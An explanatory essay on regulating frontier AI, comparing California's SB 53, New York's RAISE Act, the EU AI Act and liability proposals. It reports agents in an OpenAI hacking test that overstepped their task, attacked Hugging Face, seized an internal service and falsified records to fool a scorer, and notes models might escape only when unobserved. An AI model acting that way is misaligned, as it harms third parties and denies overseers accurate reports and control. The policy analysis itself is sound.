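The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leaders one looks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Gray Swan's tracker compares 20 models. Both include weaker systems and omit some unreleased ones, so neither figure is a count of the frontier, but they suggest that the number of developers is closer to ten than to a hundred. New models arrive quickly. A single July issue of a safety newsletter, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covers GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

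Safety practices vary widely among developers. The AI Safety Index's expert panel gave Anthropic a C+ (2.66 points out of 4), OpenAI a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous levels of capability, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

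The grades combine 37 indicators, including governance and openness, and do not measure how likely each company's models are to cause a catastrophe. A company with poor practices may also have weaker models. The institute has strong views, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

The riskiest developer can account for most of the combined risk. If eight developers each carry a risk of 0.1% and a ninth carries 1%, the ninth accounts for more than half of the total. Improvements by the other eight could not bring the total below 1%.

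### Does every deployment count?

Most deployments involve systems that are too weak to cause a catastrophe or have too little access to do so, although the no-malicious-actor argument is often stated as a claim about every deployment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million ordinary deployments each carry a 1 in 10 billion risk of catastrophe, while 20 deployments of the most capable systems each carry a 0.1% risk. The million add up to about 0.01% and the 20 to about 2%, so the 20 account for more than 99% of the total risk.

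In that case, it is true but unimportant that the risk accompanies every deployment. Premise 5, that misalignment has more occasions to occur than catastrophic misuse does, also gives the argument much less support. Only about 20 of those occasions matter, whereas a service with a billion users might have a thousand who want mass harm. The argument that misalignment is the larger danger would then have to rest on how dangerous each of the few systems is, not on the number of deployments.

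A billion uses of the same model give a flaw many chances to appear, but whether the model has the flaw is a single chance event that all those uses share. Counting each use separately therefore does not restore the advantage.

A risk confined to a few systems is easier to monitor than one spread over millions. Governments have begun to single out some of the strongest models. Hiscott and colleagues report that the US government asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 while officials assessed the model, and had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities.

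But the few dangerous systems may not be visible to the public. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a list of public products would not have included it. The group of dangerous systems may also grow as cheaper and open-weight models reach abilities that only the leading models have now. And many weak systems could do great harm together if people gradually handed them control of the economy, even though no single deployment carried much risk.

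## Should the law bind developers rather than users?

Some people conclude from the no-malicious-actor argument that the law has to place duties on those who train and release a model. If the model can do great harm even when none of its users did anything wrong, they argue, penalties on users cannot prevent that harm.

The first step is sound. A programmer who approves a faulty change from a misaligned coding system has committed no offence, and longer prison sentences for hackers would not alter what the system learned. The second step overlooks that a business deploying a model usually decides what it can access and who checks its actions. If a hospital lets an agent edit patient records without keeping backups, the developer may not know. Replit, for example, could block its coding agent from accessing customers' live databases without retraining a model.

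The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When a model causes harm by pursuing an unintended aim, that is usually the developer, who can change the training or withdraw every copy it hosts. The business that granted the model its permissions is usually the one that could most cheaply have avoided harm from granting them carelessly. OpenAI was both the developer and the business granting permissions when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

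Misuse can justify duties on developers too. An early print of New York's AI safety bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person if the developer had made that harm substantially easier or more likely. Someone who rejects the argument that misalignment needs no malicious actor could still support that rule, because a developer can refuse a terrorist's request more easily than the police can find the terrorist.

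The argument bears more on what the law should require of developers than on whether it should bind them. A law concerned only with misuse could require only filters, identity checks and protection against theft. To address misalignment, it would also have to cover training, testing and work inside the company, where there may be no outside user to stop.

### What California, New York and the EU require

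California's SB 53 covers both dangers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature was worried about "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This is a far smaller scale than "catastrophe" has meant so far. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping its developer's or user's control, or a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The comparison with a human lets the law cover a model's actions without deciding whether a model can have criminal intent.

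SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. By default, these companies must send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months. But SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, so a developer need not publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. The law would not have required one for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

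New York's law is very similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those changes in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected to the original bill because it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the statement does not have to show that the model is safe.

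The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides duties between providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market, and deployers, who use a system in their work. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign people to oversee it. People using AI for private purposes are not deployers and have none of these duties. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how model providers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

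| Law | Whom it binds | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for large companies | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The same group | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Model providers, with extra duties above 10^25 operations, and deployers of high-risk systems | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | For model providers, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Model duties since August 2025; fines for breaching them since August 2026 |

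A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large under SB 53, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The penalty may still matter because a public lawsuit by the attorney general would embarrass a company that markets itself as safe.

Congress may override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill proposed on 23 July 2026, would set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, notes that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law among those the bill would displace. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 17 September, 11 AI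 bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Booth wrote in TIME that the California and New York laws require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told him that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

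The statutes are somewhat broader than that. Both list the same four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Damage far below the threshold |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
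| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

One injury is enough for the first and third kinds, and the fourth requires no harm. The 50-person threshold is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it affects only the second and fourth kinds.

The fourth kind is the only one that might have covered the attack. It excludes deception in a test designed to bring out that behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions. However, independent investigators thought that in the cases they saw the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, which may not count as a control or a monitor. The attack would also have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. OpenAI's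 own description of it as a "warning shot" would help a prosecutor, but the limited damage would help the company. California probably did not require a report, although a court could disagree, and New York's law was not yet in force.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, made a similar claim about his own bill. Booth quotes him as saying that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that after lobbying by OpenAI and others the final law "allows companies to hide events like this". The passed version did require developers to disclose each "safety incident" within 72 hours, as the law firm Willkie (2025) explains. In the earlier print from the New York State Senate, safety incidents included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls. The attack fits both descriptions.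 But that print also required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Bores is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack showed such a risk.

California had narrowed its law in much the same way. A State Assembly analysis lists a late amendment to SB 53 that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That limit suits misalignment poorly. A warning is most useful after an escape that hurts nobody, because people can still correct the fault.

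The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further by making any loss of control of a frontier model a critical safety incident, even if it caused no harm. The bill does not define loss of control, but *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the term to include a model breaking out of its test environment. The bill sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. If that had counted as a loss of control under the bill, a report would have been due by about 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

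A report alone would not have stopped the agents. According to the same commentary, the bill requires little detail and gives officials no power to demand documents. But having to explain the early July episode to a regulator might have forced OpenAI to combine what its teams already knew, including that the agents had a message board.

How European law applies is also uncertain. Under the EU code, a provider should file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, but the AI Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That exception might cover the main model involved, which OpenAI never meant to sell. It could not cover every agent, because nearly all the others used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

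### How far should the duties go?

Disclosure is the lightest kind of duty. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. The law also makes some voluntary promises legally binding, since California can fine a large company for breaking its own framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it. For example, it could remove a pledge to pause development by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

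Disclosure also depends on what the developer knows and is willing to admit. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger, which helps because outsiders rarely see what happens inside a company. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The commentary also warns that developers required to report every escape may end up training models that try to escape only when nobody is watching. In aviation, staff who promptly report a near miss usually avoid discipline, so they have less reason to hide it. A similar rule might help with AI, though it would have to leave victims free to sue.

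Testing duties go further because they can uncover faults a developer would not have looked for. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Very large ones would also need continuing assessments by government-licensed organisations. Even from extensive tests, developers can learn little about rare failures or about models that recognise tests, and the tests themselves can be dangerous. A law that requires developers to test for hacking should also require them to contain the models during the test. SB 53 makes large developers plan for risks from internal use, though it sets no security standard they must meet. Booth's claim that no laws govern the security of internal deployments is therefore slightly too strong.

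Some earlier bills would have banned the riskiest releases. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, from 2024, would have forbidden a developer to release a model, or use it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the vetoed bill's "weaker sequel". New York's original bill contained a similar ban, and its early print set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the amended law has no such ban.

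"Unreasonable" is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. For very large developers, the U.S. House of Representatives bill explicitly asks assessors whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. That is the right comparison for society, but an assessor who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million may reach the opposite conclusion from one who thinks it is 1 in 1,000, even if they agree about everything else.

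A licensing system would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show a regulator that a model was safe enough before releasing it or using it widely. The US has no general requirement of this kind, although the Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. The regulator would soon face the problem METR had with Anthropic's evidence, which was not good enough to rule out misalignment confidently. It could refuse to license capable models, or it could license them with narrow permissions and close monitoring. Restricted licenses seem workable for ordinary business software but would be much less reassuring for a model that could defeat the monitoring.

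The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Department suspend a model if the department found an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the power covers internal use, which matters because companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them. Provisional orders would last 45 days and final orders 90. But officials would need to learn of the danger in time, and no order could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

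An outright ban needs no judgement about individual models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). A ban makes sense if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, because no test or licence could then make one acceptable. If the risk is much lower, the ban would give up large benefits to avoid a small danger. The list of precursor traits is also hard to get right, because a broad list would forbid useful systems that pose little risk, while a narrow one might let a developer come very close to superintelligence.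 A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue unless other governments joined it.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue under it, so they must rely on ordinary liability law. In most negligence cases, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If a careful developer can still build a misaligned model, as the no-malicious-actor argument implies, some victims will get nothing because nobody was negligent.

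Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the choice of rule also affects how much of an activity a company does. A company liable only for negligence has a reason to take reasonable care, but no reason to do less of the activity. A strictly liable company has a reason to do less, because it also has to pay for harm that happens despite its care. An AI developer under this rule might therefore release fewer models or hold back one whose safety it doubts.

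Neither rule deals properly with a catastrophe. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, and after a large enough disaster there may be no courts left. To address this, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes making developers strictly liable for certain harms and letting courts add punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. The damages would reflect the uninsurable risk, meaning the chance of harm too great for anyone to compensate.

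In simplified form, the extra damages would be

expected uninsurable harm ÷ probability of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit.

The invented company described earlier stood to gain $1 billion from a deployment with an expected cost to the world of $10 billion. If the deployment also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, damages of $50 billion after that accident would give the company an expected liability of the full $10 billion before it deploys. It would then have good reason to cancel the deployment.

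But if the smaller accident has only a 1% chance of happening, the damages would have to be $1 trillion. The company is worth $100 billion, so its expected loss would be at most $1 billion, which is no more than it hopes to gain. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers their own reasons to check developers' work, though insurers can pay only a limited amount.

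Weil's proposal would require courts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts disagree about by several orders of magnitude. It also depends on smaller accidents happening before the large one, so courts would have nothing to punish if a system hid a dangerous aim until it could take control. The proposal therefore suits reckless agents like those that attacked Hugging Face much better than the patient deceiver in Karnofsky's story. American courts might also resist it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, the $50 billion award would be 5,000 times as large.

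The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some loss of property or data. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely.

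Manufacturers can still defend themselves by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can limit this defence. It could protect a developer in exactly the situation the no-malicious-actor argument is about, where the company tested a model carefully and no known test would have found the fault. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it.

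### The case for regulating uses

Some AI researchers think laws should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made this argument against SB 1047 in 2024, comparing AI to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a similar case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He thinks a developer cannot make a general-purpose model safe against every use without crippling it. He also argues that strict rules on development would concentrate the technology in a few companies and governments, which could abuse it, while everyone else lost the means to study it or defend themselves.

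Narayanan and Kapoor give the most detailed version in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will attach an honest invoice or a malicious link, so the harm depends on facts outside the model. They conclude that defences should mostly be outside the model too, for example in email filters and the systems that criminals attack.

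These arguments give strong reasons to doubt that developers can prevent all misuse, but they apply less well to misalignment. An electric motor in a blender does not act outside its intended use, whereas OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their task when they attacked Hugging Face, partly because of their training. A rule about applications would also have missed the attack, because it happened before any customer had used the main model.

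Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor have a point about misalignment. Although a tendency may belong to a model, the harm it does depends heavily on the setting, as OpenAI found when it tested the same models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This supports duties on businesses that give agents access to payments, medical records or power grids, whoever trained the model. The EU's division between providers and deployers fits this reasoning better than the American state laws, which bind only developers.

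The worry about competition is also serious, because audits, legal advice and reports cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost OpenAI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address this by reserving most duties for large companies, so few apply to a university group or a new business. Open models are harder to accommodate, because a law that required developers to monitor or withdraw downloaded copies would in effect forbid open release. Howard would count that as a major loss, since outside researchers use these models to study misalignment. But a fault in an open model is also harder to correct, because developers can't control downloaded copies. A reasonable compromise would require more testing before an open release and fewer duties afterwards.

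### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, much as financial regulators supervise a bank as a whole and not only its individual loans. The rules could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, so regulators would not need to decide which individual models are dangerous.

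Some argue that the computing power used to train a model is becoming a poor guide to what it can do, partly because models can improve their answers by reasoning for longer when people use them. A rule about individual models may also miss risks from how a company works, such as poor security or unsupervised automated research.

Their proposal fits what happened at OpenAI. The attack involved a research model, a test, a training run and several teams that failed to share what they knew. A regulator looking only at models on sale would have seen little of this. If most of the catastrophic risk comes from a few very capable systems, some never released to the public, it is also cheaper to supervise the few companies that can build them than to police millions of deployments.

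SB 53 already does part of this by combining a computing threshold with a revenue threshold and covering internal use. The U.S. House bill adds a spending test. A developer counts as large if it has trained a frontier model, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This covers a rich laboratory that trains powerful models but sells little, which a revenue test alone would exclude.

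Rules for large companies can fall out of date as the technology becomes cheaper. A small firm might distil a leading model, or a criminal might retrain an open one, without coming near the spending threshold. The House bill lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, while *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends letting them lower the computing-power threshold but not raise it. In SB 53, California's legislature warned that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.
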